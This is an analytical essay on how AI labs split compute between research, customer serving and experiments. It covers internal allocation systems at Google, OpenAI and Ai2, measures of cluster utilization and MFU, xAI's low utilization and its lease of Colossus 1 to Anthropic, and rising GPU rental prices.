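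The multiplier for Anthropic is uncertain too. If free access cost nothing, the company's R&D compute could have been as high as $6.57 billion in the first half of 2026, and moving the compute used for paid serving to R&D would then have multiplied R&D compute by 1.36 instead of 1.40. The uncertainty is larger for the third quarter. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it booked in advance, so much of the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute may have gone to customers. If all of it did, R&D got at most $4.9 billion that quarter, and ending all serving would have at least doubled R&D compute. The increase would be smaller if some of the short-term compute went to R&D, as it may have.

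A less painful option for a growing lab is to give new machines to research and leave its customers with what they have. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months from October 2026 total $69.8 billion, according to Sacra, and nearly all its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives its compute spending for all of 2025 as $7.33 billion, which implies about $22 billion for the 12 months to September 2026. The company may therefore soon have around three times as much to spend on compute as in the past year.

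Suppose a lab uses two-thirds of its compute for R&D, and its total compute then triples. If the lab keeps the same split, R&D compute also triples. If it gives every new machine to R&D, R&D compute quadruples, which is only 1.33 times what the same split would have provided. Still, a lab that knew automated researchers were coming could prepare by giving all new machines to R&D, without turning away existing customers, provided those customers' demand did not grow.

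### Labs that rent accelerators to each other

Some labs supply compute to their rivals. Rijo reports that Google, which develops the Gemini models, has agreed to provide Anthropic with at least $121.3 billion of cloud computing over several years. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is to rent Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Once all the GPUs are delivered, which is expected in December 2026, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month. Three months' rent at that rate would nearly equal Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

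These deals suggest that SpaceXAI expects the rent to be worth more than what its own researchers would do with those GPUs. That could be because it has few good experiments waiting, or because the rent is extremely high and will pay for more hardware later. In either case, it could put those GPUs to research fairly soon. Tom's Hardware reports that either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. If SpaceXAI did so, compute would move from Anthropic to SpaceXAI, and the total available for research across the industry might not change much.

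Comparable breakdowns for the other large labs may be slow to appear. Google and Meta build models inside much bigger businesses, so their total spending on data centers is a poor guide to the share their researchers get. Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI and SpaceX would bring new data. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the listing won't happen in 2026. The best estimate of how OpenAI splits its R&D compute is therefore still from a period when the company was much smaller.

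### What the R&D totals hide

None of these figures measures compute for experiments alone. Epoch AI has written that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, but Denain and Wu estimate final runs and subtract them to get the rest of R&D. That remainder also includes data generation, internal inference and models that a lab trains but never releases. Tom's Hardware's figure for Anthropic is broader because it includes the final runs.

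If experiments are only a small part of the remainder, a lab could multiply them by more than the table suggests. Suppose half of OpenAI's $4.5 billion remainder in 2024 went to experiments. Moving all other R&D compute to experiments, including the compute for final runs, would have given them 2.2 times as much compute. For a sixteenfold increase to be possible within R&D, experiments would have had to use only about $300 million, or 6% of the R&D total. This seems unlikely for a lab whose rivals and successors all report spending heavily on research, but the published estimates don't rule it out.

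Data generation may be the easiest of these categories to interrupt. A lab can generate training data with many separate copies of a model, pause for a few weeks and continue later. If the lab has also postponed its next release, it needs the data less urgently. But some of the data is for the experiments themselves, and a new training method may be impossible to test without it. None of these four labs has published how much compute it uses to generate data.

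Internal inference is harder to cut, because staff increasingly depend on it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the time. If internal inference had taken a tenth of its R&D compute in the first half of the year, a staff of that size would have used about $112,000 of compute each, or around $900 per working day. That is plausible for an engineer running many AI agents all day, but seems high for most other employees.

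Running many agents can be inexpensive. In one biology project that Sacra describes, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At $50 per million tokens, the public price for output from one of Anthropic's most expensive models, this would have cost at most $10,500. A lab's total internal inference depends on how many such projects it runs and how much text its models generate during reinforcement learning, which the lab could reasonably count as either training or inference.

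Compute spent on large unreleased models is the most ambiguous part of the remainder. A lab may train such a model to learn whether a method works at full scale, which makes the run an experiment, and perhaps one of the more informative ones. Or it may have planned to release the model and dropped it after poor results. Both count as R&D compute in the accounts, but the lab would lose knowledge by skipping the first kind of run and almost nothing by skipping the second, if anyone could have foreseen the results.

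## How researchers inside a lab get accelerators

Even in a lab that spends most of its compute on R&D, a researcher with an untested idea may be unable to get accelerators for it. Someone has to choose which experiments run, and labs have tried several ways of choosing. If a lab had ten times as many researchers, they would all have to get accelerators through the lab's system.

### Google's internal market and what replaced it

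Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs until 2023, ran an internal market for chips. Dai and another former Google researcher, Anna Goldie, told the Los Angeles Times that each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price moved with demand. Brain's researchers worked with little supervision, so someone with a strange idea mainly needed enough credits to try it. Goldie said some colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation.

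A hypothetical example shows why pooling helped. Suppose 100 researchers each get 100 credits a day and share 1,000 chips. If they all spend everything, a chip costs 10 credits a day and each researcher can afford 10 chips. A researcher who needs 100 chips for an experiment has to borrow nine colleagues' credits. If half the researchers are away and don't spend their credits, the price falls to 5 credits and the others can afford 20 chips each. If the lab instead hires 900 more researchers on the same terms, the price rises to 100 credits and each researcher can afford one chip.

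A market like this gives researchers a reason not to waste compute, because credits spent on a pointless run can't be used for a good one. In theory, the least valuable running job should then be worth about as much as the best waiting one, at least in the researchers' opinion. The company may value jobs differently, since a researcher could spend months of credits on a problem that will never improve a Google product.

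The market also dates from a time when models were small enough that a meaningful project needed little compute. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google invested heavily in large language models. In 2023, it merged Brain with DeepMind, a London lab with a more top-down structure. Current and former employees say compute now goes mostly to people on high-priority projects, such as improving Gemini.

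Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai says supply is tight whenever the company is training a large model. He says one large run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, which led some people to abandon their work. If Dai is right, Google can move compute from research to a large training run fairly quickly, and could presumably move it back too. The pause also suggests that Google had too few suitable accelerators idle, since it could otherwise have used those for the run.

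The new system affects which ideas researchers propose. According to Dai, people who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at top labs work on language models even if they are more interested in something else. They want the compute, the promotions and the glory of the big training run, and they may get no accelerators if they refuse. Dai seems to have given up on his visual-reasoning project at Google after talking to colleagues, before anyone had formally turned it down. He founded a startup, Elorian, to work on it instead.

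Joining the top-priority project did not guarantee compute either. Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of it when he worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. When he later worked on Gemini, he felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that the next major advances would come from reinforcement learning, but they were not sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 and founded ReflectionAI.

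Google says it allocates compute through a "rigorous, ongoing process" that directs it to the top priorities and balances the needs of current customers and users against long-term investment in research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, because everything else Google does depends on them. He also concedes that the company is short of compute in the near term. Google Cloud had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver in spring 2026, so researchers are competing for compute with customers who have already signed contracts.

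Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to move compute to projects he thinks are important, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal in the article that the Hindustan Times carried. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, had expressed frustration about how little compute went to long-term research. If both accounts are accurate, a researcher with an unusual idea might have had a better chance of getting compute by persuading Brin than by persuading Hassabis.

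Google's attempt to keep Goldie is another sign that managers can change allocations when they have a strong enough reason. Google offered her more compute to stay, but she left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which launched in late 2025. She says the startup, after raising $335 million, has about as much compute as Google had offered her. At Google, she had needed permission from "like 10 layers above me". Google was apparently willing to take compute from something else to keep her, though probably partly to avoid losing her to a startup.

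Google also cut the compute of one of its most senior researchers, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and then left to start Character.AI. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back with some of his researchers, and it made him a co-lead of Gemini, according to The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI*. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI.

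Google paid $2.7 billion for Shazeer, enough to rent about 150,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour, and then gave his team less compute. The money was already spent, so it was no reason to favor his team over a better project. We can't tell whether Google chose well without knowing what the other project was. It is also uncertain whether the cut made him leave. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes his exit as part of a flurry of departures from several labs, at a time of intense competition for talent.

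### OpenAI's budgets and rankings

Shazeer was unlikely to find spare compute by joining OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, says in Tae Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company has been short of compute for many years. He says every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that the "most intense internal conversations" are about how to divide it.

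Before May 2024, OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, according to sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). A researcher who started a project between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, meaning GPUs beyond the budget. Senior managers decided on these requests and routinely rejected the Superalignment team's. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

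Under quarterly budgets, a researcher who has an idea at a random time waits about six and a half weeks on average for the next meeting, unless they get flex compute. A human can tolerate that delay, but an AI researcher that thought 30 times as fast, as in the scenario Forethought put to its interviewees, could do nearly four years' worth of thinking in that time. A lab with such researchers would have to allocate compute much more often, or leave large decisions to the teams.

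By December 2025, OpenAI's research leaders were reviewing projects more often. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said that every one to two months he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, tried to understand each one and ranked them. The allocation of compute then showed the research staff of about 500 what the priorities were. Chen said that people were "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for GPUs, and that his hardest decisions were about projects OpenAI could not fund at the time.

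Ranking so many projects takes a lot of attention. If Chen and Pachocki spent 20 minutes on each, one round would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. They presumably spent much less on most of them, and a short look is a poor way to judge an untested idea. With ten times as many projects, a round at that pace would take 25 weeks, but rounds are only one to two months apart. AI systems might help with the ranking, but until people trusted them to do it, Chen and Pachocki's time could limit research even if accelerators were available.

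Untested ideas did not necessarily rank last for compute. Chen said that OpenAI spent more compute on exploration than on training the models it releases, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. His example was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI bet on them more than two years before the interview, when the idea was unpopular. Chen was competing with Meta for staff, so he had a reason to make OpenAI sound supportive of exploratory research. He also said that he and Pachocki considered the "core roadmap" when they ranked projects, so ideas far from it may have had a poor chance of getting compute.

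OpenAI also takes compute away from whole lines of work. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says the company's top two priorities are a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and that it will not have enough compute even for those. By then, OpenAI had shut down its video generation. A researcher there with a promising idea about video would have found it hard to get compute for even a small experiment.

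The people in charge have changed since Chen described the process. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product and business side, stepped back in 2026 because of illness, as Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reports. Brockman now runs both the products and the computing infrastructure, according to CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*. This could make it easier to move accelerators from users to researchers, or harder if he puts the products first.

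Outsiders know much less about how researchers get compute at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's prospectus describes a shared pool but not how an individual gets a share. The evidence on Meta concerns a request from outside the company. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke by phone with Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seeking more compute. Meta debated whether to give Anthropic chips and decided against it for the time being, according to the Hindustan Times. Meta's leaders may have had better uses for the chips, or may not have wanted to help a competitor.

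### Ai2's scheduler

Ai2, a research institute that develops open AI models, has published a much more detailed account, *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026). In it, Ai2's infrastructure team explains why it replaced the software that assigns jobs to GPUs. About 150 researchers there share several thousand Nvidia GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024. At any moment, they have asked for two to three times as many GPUs as are available.

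Under the old system, researchers gave each job a priority and could protect it from preemption, so the scheduler could not stop it to make room for another job. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could use at once, but its unprotected jobs could run on any idle GPUs.

Researchers soon found ways around these rules. Those who needed to fix a bug could not get GPUs fast enough, so some started jobs that did nothing and kept them running until they needed the hardware, which Ai2 calls "squatting". Eventually every job that ran was marked high priority and anything lower got no GPU time, so a speculative experiment honestly marked low priority would never have run. On-call engineers spent most of their response time negotiating the shutdown of protected jobs on machines that needed repair.

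Users were gaming compute allocation rules before large language models existed. Ai2 cites an anecdote from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to jobs with high utilization. People running jobs there added infinite loops to their code, which kept the machines busy without producing anything.

Ai2 first tried to control priorities more tightly, then gave important projects their own GPUs. The dedicated GPUs sat idle at times because teams are ready to run experiments at different times. If two teams each own 100 GPUs but have work for them only half the year, and never at the same time, half of the GPU time is wasted. If each team instead gets half of the total GPU time, it can use all 200 GPUs during its busy half, and no time is wasted.

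The new system follows the second approach. Ai2's leaders decide in advance what share of GPU time each research effort should get, and managers divide their share among their projects and researchers. Ai2 thinks this works better than planning a schedule, because nobody can forecast demand precisely when it depends on the results of experiments that haven't been run.

Within these budgets, the scheduler uses fair shares. Nvidia explains the general idea with two teams that have the same priority and entitlement. One team runs job after job while the other team's job waits indefinitely. For example, if the first team's jobs need 10 GPUs each and the waiting job needs 64, the scheduler may fill every gap of 10 as soon as it opens, so 64 are never free at once. Nvidia's remedy is to count past use, moving a team down the queue if it has recently used a lot of extra GPU time and up if it has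 been waiting. Over days or weeks, each team then gets roughly its share.

Ai2 also added time-slicing, which generally means that jobs take turns on the same hardware instead of keeping it until they finish. Researchers have less reason to squat on GPUs if they can count on getting a turn soon. Ai2 built the system to shorten waits and choose more valuable jobs while keeping the GPUs fully occupied. Choosing better jobs could therefore be a large improvement without changing occupancy.

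The main advantage of being allocated GPU time is that a researcher can try an untested idea without defending each run to a committee. But an idea that belongs to no funded project may start with no GPU time unless a manager has kept some in reserve. If Ai2 had ten times as many researchers sharing the same GPUs, each would get a tenth as much time on average, and its leaders would have to decide whose work deserved more.

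*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes a scheduler at Runway, a company that trains video-generation models. The scheduler reserves a quota of GPUs for each team's critical work. Jobs from a shared queue can borrow GPUs that a team isn't using, but the scheduler stops those jobs when the team needs the GPUs back. Runway reports that GPU utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, would mean the same hardware was in use a third more of the time. Such a system can suit experiments on untested ideas if they can run in short pieces and survive interruptions.

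### What a queue or a refusal tells us

To get accelerators, a researcher inside a lab may have to spend credits, wait weeks, or work on something closer to the next product. Labs also refuse some requests. The queues and refusals are good evidence that labs don't have spare accelerators for everyone who wants them.

*Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) points out that GPUs in shared clusters often sit idle while jobs wait, so a queue is weak evidence that the hardware is full. Runway's gain from improving its scheduler also suggests that a lab can have a lot of unused capacity beforehand.

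The length of a queue can overstate or understate demand. When requests are free, people request more than they need, so Ai2's figure of two to three times supply may include many jobs that researchers would drop if they had to pay for them. At Google, by contrast, Dai apparently gave up before making a formal request. If many researchers do the same, a lab's records will understate demand, and the ideas missing from those records may be the most unusual ones.

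A lab that refuses a request for accelerators may still be running jobs worth less than the refused one. At Ai2, some users held GPUs with worthless jobs while other people's experiments waited, so the lab had spare compute even though those GPUs were occupied. This squatting may have taken only a small part of the cluster, and a company that watches its costs closely may allow less of it. But managers at larger labs can't examine every job either, and researchers there also know more about their own work than they admit.

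Most of the named critics of Google's system now work for startups. Dai, Goldie and Antonoglou founded theirs, and McGrath is chief scientist at Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. They benefit if investors and recruits believe that good ideas can't get compute at Google. Researchers who got the compute they wanted had less reason to leave, and nobody in the Los Angeles Times' account speaks for them. The former employees are probably reliable on how the system worked, since Dai and Goldie agree about the credit market and Google admits to a shortage. They are less reliable on whether their own projects deserved the accelerators more than the projects that got them.

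Investors provide a partial check on that. Goldie's backers put in $335 million, so people with their own money at stake thought her plans justified a lot of compute. But investors fund a whole company for its possible profits, and a project can be a good investment without being the best use of Google's accelerators.

Antonoglou's case is stronger, because something like his idea has since been tested on a large scale. He wanted more compute for reinforcement learning at Google at about the time OpenAI was betting on reasoning models, and reinforcement learning is central to those models. Chen says nobody in the field would now do without them. If Antonoglou's account is right, Google probably had less valuable work running that it could have stopped, though that is much easier to see in hindsight. Google may also have turned down many other proposals that would have failed, and the people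 who made them have little reason to tell a newspaper about it.

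## How much hardware stands idle, works below capacity or could be rented

In the December 2024 discussion, Ruthenis expected labs' accelerators to be running experiments day and night already. Records from some large research clusters come fairly close to this, with jobs on more than four-fifths of the chips and other jobs waiting. But a chip running a job may still do only a small part of the work it could. Labs differ greatly in how much of this unused capacity they could recover, and how soon.

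### From installed chips to useful work

A lab loses capacity at several points between installing a chip and getting useful work from it. Some chips are broken or under repair, and availability is the share that are healthy and ready for work. Some healthy chips have no job, which lowers occupancy. A job that has its chips still spends time starting up and, after a breakdown, repeating work it had already done. While it is making progress, its MFU determines how much useful arithmetic it does. Multiplying the four shares gives the useful work of the whole cluster:

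useful share of peak = availability × occupancy × productive time × MFU

Here is an invented cluster of 10,000 chips:

| Step | Share that remains | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | | 10,000 |
| Healthy and ready for work | 95% | 9,500 |
| Assigned to a job | 90% | 8,550 |
| Making progress | 90% | 7,695 |
| Useful arithmetic (MFU) | 35% | equal to 2,693 at full peak |

This cluster does 27% of the arithmetic it theoretically could, although jobs occupy 90% of its healthy chips. Filling every idle chip or eliminating all breakdowns and slow starts would each let the lab do 11% more work. Raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 35% to 45% would let it do 29% more. No lab gets close to 100% MFU, so most of the missing 73% can't be recovered.

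*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google, similarly measures how efficiently the company's TPUs are used by multiplying three strictly defined shares. For the first, a job counts as having its chips only when it has all of them at once, so having 63 of a required 64 counts as having none. For the second, running time counts only if the job saves the resulting progress. The third is the ideal time for the calculation divided by the time it actually took.

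These shares can move in opposite directions. If a job is waiting for ordinary processors to prepare its data, faster code on the TPUs will shorten each calculation, but the TPUs will then wait longer for the next batch, and the job will finish no sooner. An engineer who measured only the speed of the calculation would see a large improvement even though the lab had gained nothing.

### Records from large clusters

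The most detailed public record from a leading company's research clusters comes from Meta. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 11 months of data, covering 4 million jobs, from two clusters with about 24,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs between them. Utilization averaged 83% on the larger cluster and 85% on the smaller one, which would leave about 2,700 and 1,200 GPUs idle at a typical moment.

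Yet Kokolis and colleagues describe the clusters as "fully loaded", and any downtime caused long queues. A large experiment can't use a few scattered free GPUs, and some of the unused GPUs were presumably under repair. If Meta had been able to use them all, it would have gained about a fifth more GPU time.

Breakdowns disrupt large jobs much more than small ones, because one faulty part can stop every chip in the job. At Meta, the expected time before a hardware failure was 47.7 days for a job on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for one on 1,024 GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues project 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs.

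To limit the damage, a job regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and returns to the latest one after a failure. For a long, high-priority job that hardly ever queues, Kokolis and colleagues approximate the productive share of its time as

productive share ≈ (1 − (*r* + *c*/2) ÷ *M*) ÷ (1 + *s* ÷ *c*)

where *M* is the average time between failures, *r* the time to restart, *c* the time between checkpoints and *s* the time to save one. Each failure costs the restart plus, on average, half the work since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes time of its own, and the best interval is roughly √(2*sM*). If restarting and saving each take 5 minutes, the 1,024-GPU job should save every 69 minutes and will be productive about 85% of the time. The job on 16,384 GPUs would manage roughly 70%, and the one on 8 GPUs almost 99%.

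Hardware failures hit jobs that used 19% of GPU time on Meta's larger cluster, but most of that time was not lost, because the jobs could resume from their checkpoints. The failures also disrupted other work, because an important job may push less important jobs off their GPUs when it restarts. One 1,024-GPU job that kept failing and restarting did this 548 times. The data predate the 2026 shortage, and Meta's newer clusters may behave differently.

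Google's TPUs appear to be at least as busy. By Wongpanich and colleagues' strict measure, the company's internal jobs of every size had all their chips more than 95% of the time. Very large and very small jobs did best because the scheduler was more likely to interrupt medium-sized ones. Operators may also leave some machines underused on purpose so that urgent jobs can start quickly, and using those machines for experiments would delay the urgent jobs.

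Smaller clusters can have long queues and very low use at the same time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a cluster where the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that asked for one GPU and two days for jobs that asked for several. Over ten days, the cluster's GPUs averaged 29% compute utilization. This measures how busy the processors inside the chips were, so the average is lowered both by GPUs without a job and by GPUs whose jobs barely used them.

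Fixed quotas can leave GPUs idle while jobs wait. *DeepShare* (2026) examines a university cluster of 219 GPUs that 12 groups shared through monthly quotas. Users submitted most jobs by day and used up their group's quota in bursts, after which further jobs waited despite unused GPUs. Average compute utilization was 19.8% over a week. The paper also cites studies of production clusters that found utilization of 25% to 52%.

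*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarizes a study of records from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The study found many idle GPUs in total, but they were scattered across machines, had too few CPUs alongside them, were too far apart on the network, or were already reserved. Better scheduling could recover some of them, especially for experiments that need only one or two GPUs. A university or cloud provider can tolerate more of this waste than a lab competing with rivals for every chip, so these clusters are poor evidence of how many GPUs sit idle at OpenAI or Google.

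### xAI's 11%

The lowest utilization figure for a large lab comes from an internal memo at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. Business Insider first reported on the memo in April 2026. According to its article, *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, Nicolls, who wrote the memo, called the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low". The company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

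The Information then reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in the memo. A researcher at a rival firm considered this "appallingly low" but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

The comparison with Meta and Google comes from Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, which gives rates of "up to" 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. The headline applies these rates to whole fleets, but "up to" suggests they are the companies' best results, perhaps on single training runs. If so, comparing them with xAI's average over several weeks exaggerates the gap.

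The count of 550,000 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's two main sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, but this unit counts a more powerful chip as more than one. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Colossus 1 at roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, although it holds only about 220,000 chips.

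MFU measures arithmetic, so every GPU in a cluster can be busy around the clock at an MFU of 11%. Mujtaba equated the 11% with using about 60,000 of the 550,000 GPUs, which could easily lead readers to think the other 89% stood idle. The Information does report that GPU use drops when researchers stop to analyze results and decide what to try next, so the memo's figure may reflect both idle chips and chips working slowly.

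A fleet that achieves 11% of its theoretical peak may or may not have idle GPUs. Suppose two labs have 500,000 GPUs each. The first runs jobs on all of them at 11% of peak. The second runs jobs on only 137,500 at 40% of peak, which also averages 11% across the fleet, and leaves 362,500 idle. New researchers at the second lab could start experiments on the idle GPUs immediately, while those at the first would have to wait for a free GPU or improve the software. It is unclear from the public reports which of these labs xAI resembled more.

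Raising MFU from 11% to 43% would give a lab about 3.9 times as much useful arithmetic from the same chips. A lab with 550,000 GPUs would need about 1.6 million more to get the same increase by adding hardware. Raising MFU could therefore be the largest source of extra compute inside any single lab.

But getting it takes the lab a lot of software work. Engineers have to divide each model among the chips so that few of them wait for the others, move data between chips while calculations continue, and supply training data fast enough. They also have to test each change at full scale, because a method that works on 1,000 GPUs may fail on 100,000. Mujtaba reports a target of 50% at xAI, with no date.

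Colossus 1's mix of chips may explain part of the problem. It holds about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to a Mirae Asset Securities analysis in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. When one training run uses all three, the faster chips finish each step early and sit idle until the slowest finish. If a GB200 took 4 seconds for its part of a step and an H100 took 10, the GB200 would be idle 60% of the time. However, xAI could have avoided this by running separate jobs on each kind of chip, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

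*xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short online summary of The Information's report, also claims that some teams reran finished tests to make their usage look better. If that is true, xAI could have freed those GPUs immediately without losing any useful work.

### The lease of Colossus 1

In late March 2026, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, visited Musk at xAI's offices to negotiate for compute, according to the Hindustan Times. In early May, the companies announced that Anthropic would take all of Colossus 1. Anthropic expected access to more than 220,000 GPUs within the month, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. A lab with money and a willing supplier could get that much working hardware in little more than two months.

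Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it still had "sufficient capacity" for its own models (IBTimes UK, *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*). A Chinese report on the same prospectus describes the lease as a way for SpaceX to earn money from unused compute (IT之家, *Anthropic 与 SpaceX 签署最高 845 亿美元算力协议*).

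This is the clearest known case of a large lab with compute to spare. SpaceX had a reason to reassure investors that the lease would not hurt Grok, but its willingness to lease out the whole site supports that claim. The chips may still have been in use, however. Just before the announcement, xAI gave customers two weeks' notice that it would shut down several older Grok models, and Willison wondered whether Colossus 1 had been running them.

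xAI could have used the site for research despite its mixture of chips. A small experiment needs only one kind of chip, so the H100s alone could have run 18,750 8-GPU experiments at once. Musk chose to rent the site out instead. Mirae's analysts estimated the rent for Colossus 1 at $5 to 6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per GPU-hour.

Anthropic used the new capacity, which had been spare at another lab, to serve its subscribers. On the day of the announcement, it doubled the five-hour usage limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for two groups of subscribers. The extra capacity may still have helped Anthropic's research if it kept the company from taking accelerators away from its own researchers.

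SpaceXAI can't easily reverse the decision yet. The agreements later grew to cover much more hardware, and they could end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). In November, Musk said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite.

### Why experiments use chips less fully

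Final training runs usually achieve a higher MFU than experiments, so extra accelerators given to researchers may do less arithmetic than a lab's best figures suggest. *SAKURAONE* (2026) provides some of the closest evidence, from a cluster that developers used for a language-model project. Large jobs kept their GPUs very busy, while small ones spent most of their time at low utilization. GPU utilization is a cruder measure than MFU, and the data cover only that one project.

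One reason is that tuning a small experiment is seldom worth an engineer's time. A 10% cut in the GPU-hours of SmolLM3's final run would have saved about 27,600 GPU-hours, or $55,000 at $2 an hour. The same percentage cut in one of the team's 290-GPU-hour tests would have saved $58. The problem is worst for new methods, because nobody has yet written fast code for them, and much of that code would be wasted if the method failed.

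Startup also takes up a larger share of a short run. If loading the program and data takes 15 minutes, that is a quarter of a one-hour test but a negligible part of a 30-day run. Small models can also leave part of a powerful chip idle because they don't give it enough arithmetic to do at once.

Cheap automated engineers could change this calculation. If an AI system could tune a test for $10, saving $58 would be worthwhile, and labs might start optimizing thousands of experiments that they now run with slow code. Experiments with an MFU of 10% or 15% could gain substantially. But no published study has measured how much faster a lab's ordinary experiments would run after tuning, and some would still spend most of their time starting up.

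### Compute outside the labs

A lab that has used all its spare compute can try to rent more, and most of the world's AI compute is still outside the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the 12 to 16 million then operating worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta together probably had less than half. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

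The rest therefore amounted to at least 6 to 8 million H100-equivalents. Renting a tenth of it would have increased OpenAI's compute by 35% to 47%. But very little of this hardware was available to rent. It was already running recommendation systems for social media, models from smaller developers, and AI for biology, robotics and video. A lab would have had to outbid its existing users.

This outside supply is also shrinking as a share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have around 80% within five years. Their compute could then grow no faster than the chip industry.

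Rental prices rose sharply in 2026, though the size of the rise differs between price indexes. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article, gives figures from the data firm Silicon Data up to August. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* gives figures from another data firm, Ornn, for the spring, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives Ornn's figures for the year to late October. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100 and H200.

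| Chip | Index | Period in 2026 | Hourly rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Silicon Data | January to August | from just under $2 to nearly $3 |
| H100 | Ornn | January to October | up 35% |
| H200 | Ornn | January to October | up 160% |
| B200 | Silicon Data | January to August | from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 |
| B200 | Ornn | January to October | up 120% |
| Blackwell chips | Ornn | two months to April | from $2.75 to $4.08, up 48% |

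The indexes probably cover different kinds of contract, and Ornn's spring figures are for short-notice rentals, whose prices tend to vary more. Even so, both show that older chips had become more expensive to rent, when we would normally expect them to lose value. This is good evidence that few owners had usable GPUs standing idle, because they could have rented them out at a profit. A lab that left 1,000 H100s idle for a year at $3 an hour each would forgo about $26 million in rental income.

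The higher price alone would not stop a large lab from running more experiments. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at $3 an hour costs $263 million, less than 3% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Finding the hardware is often harder than paying for it. J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, said in April that the electric power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute.

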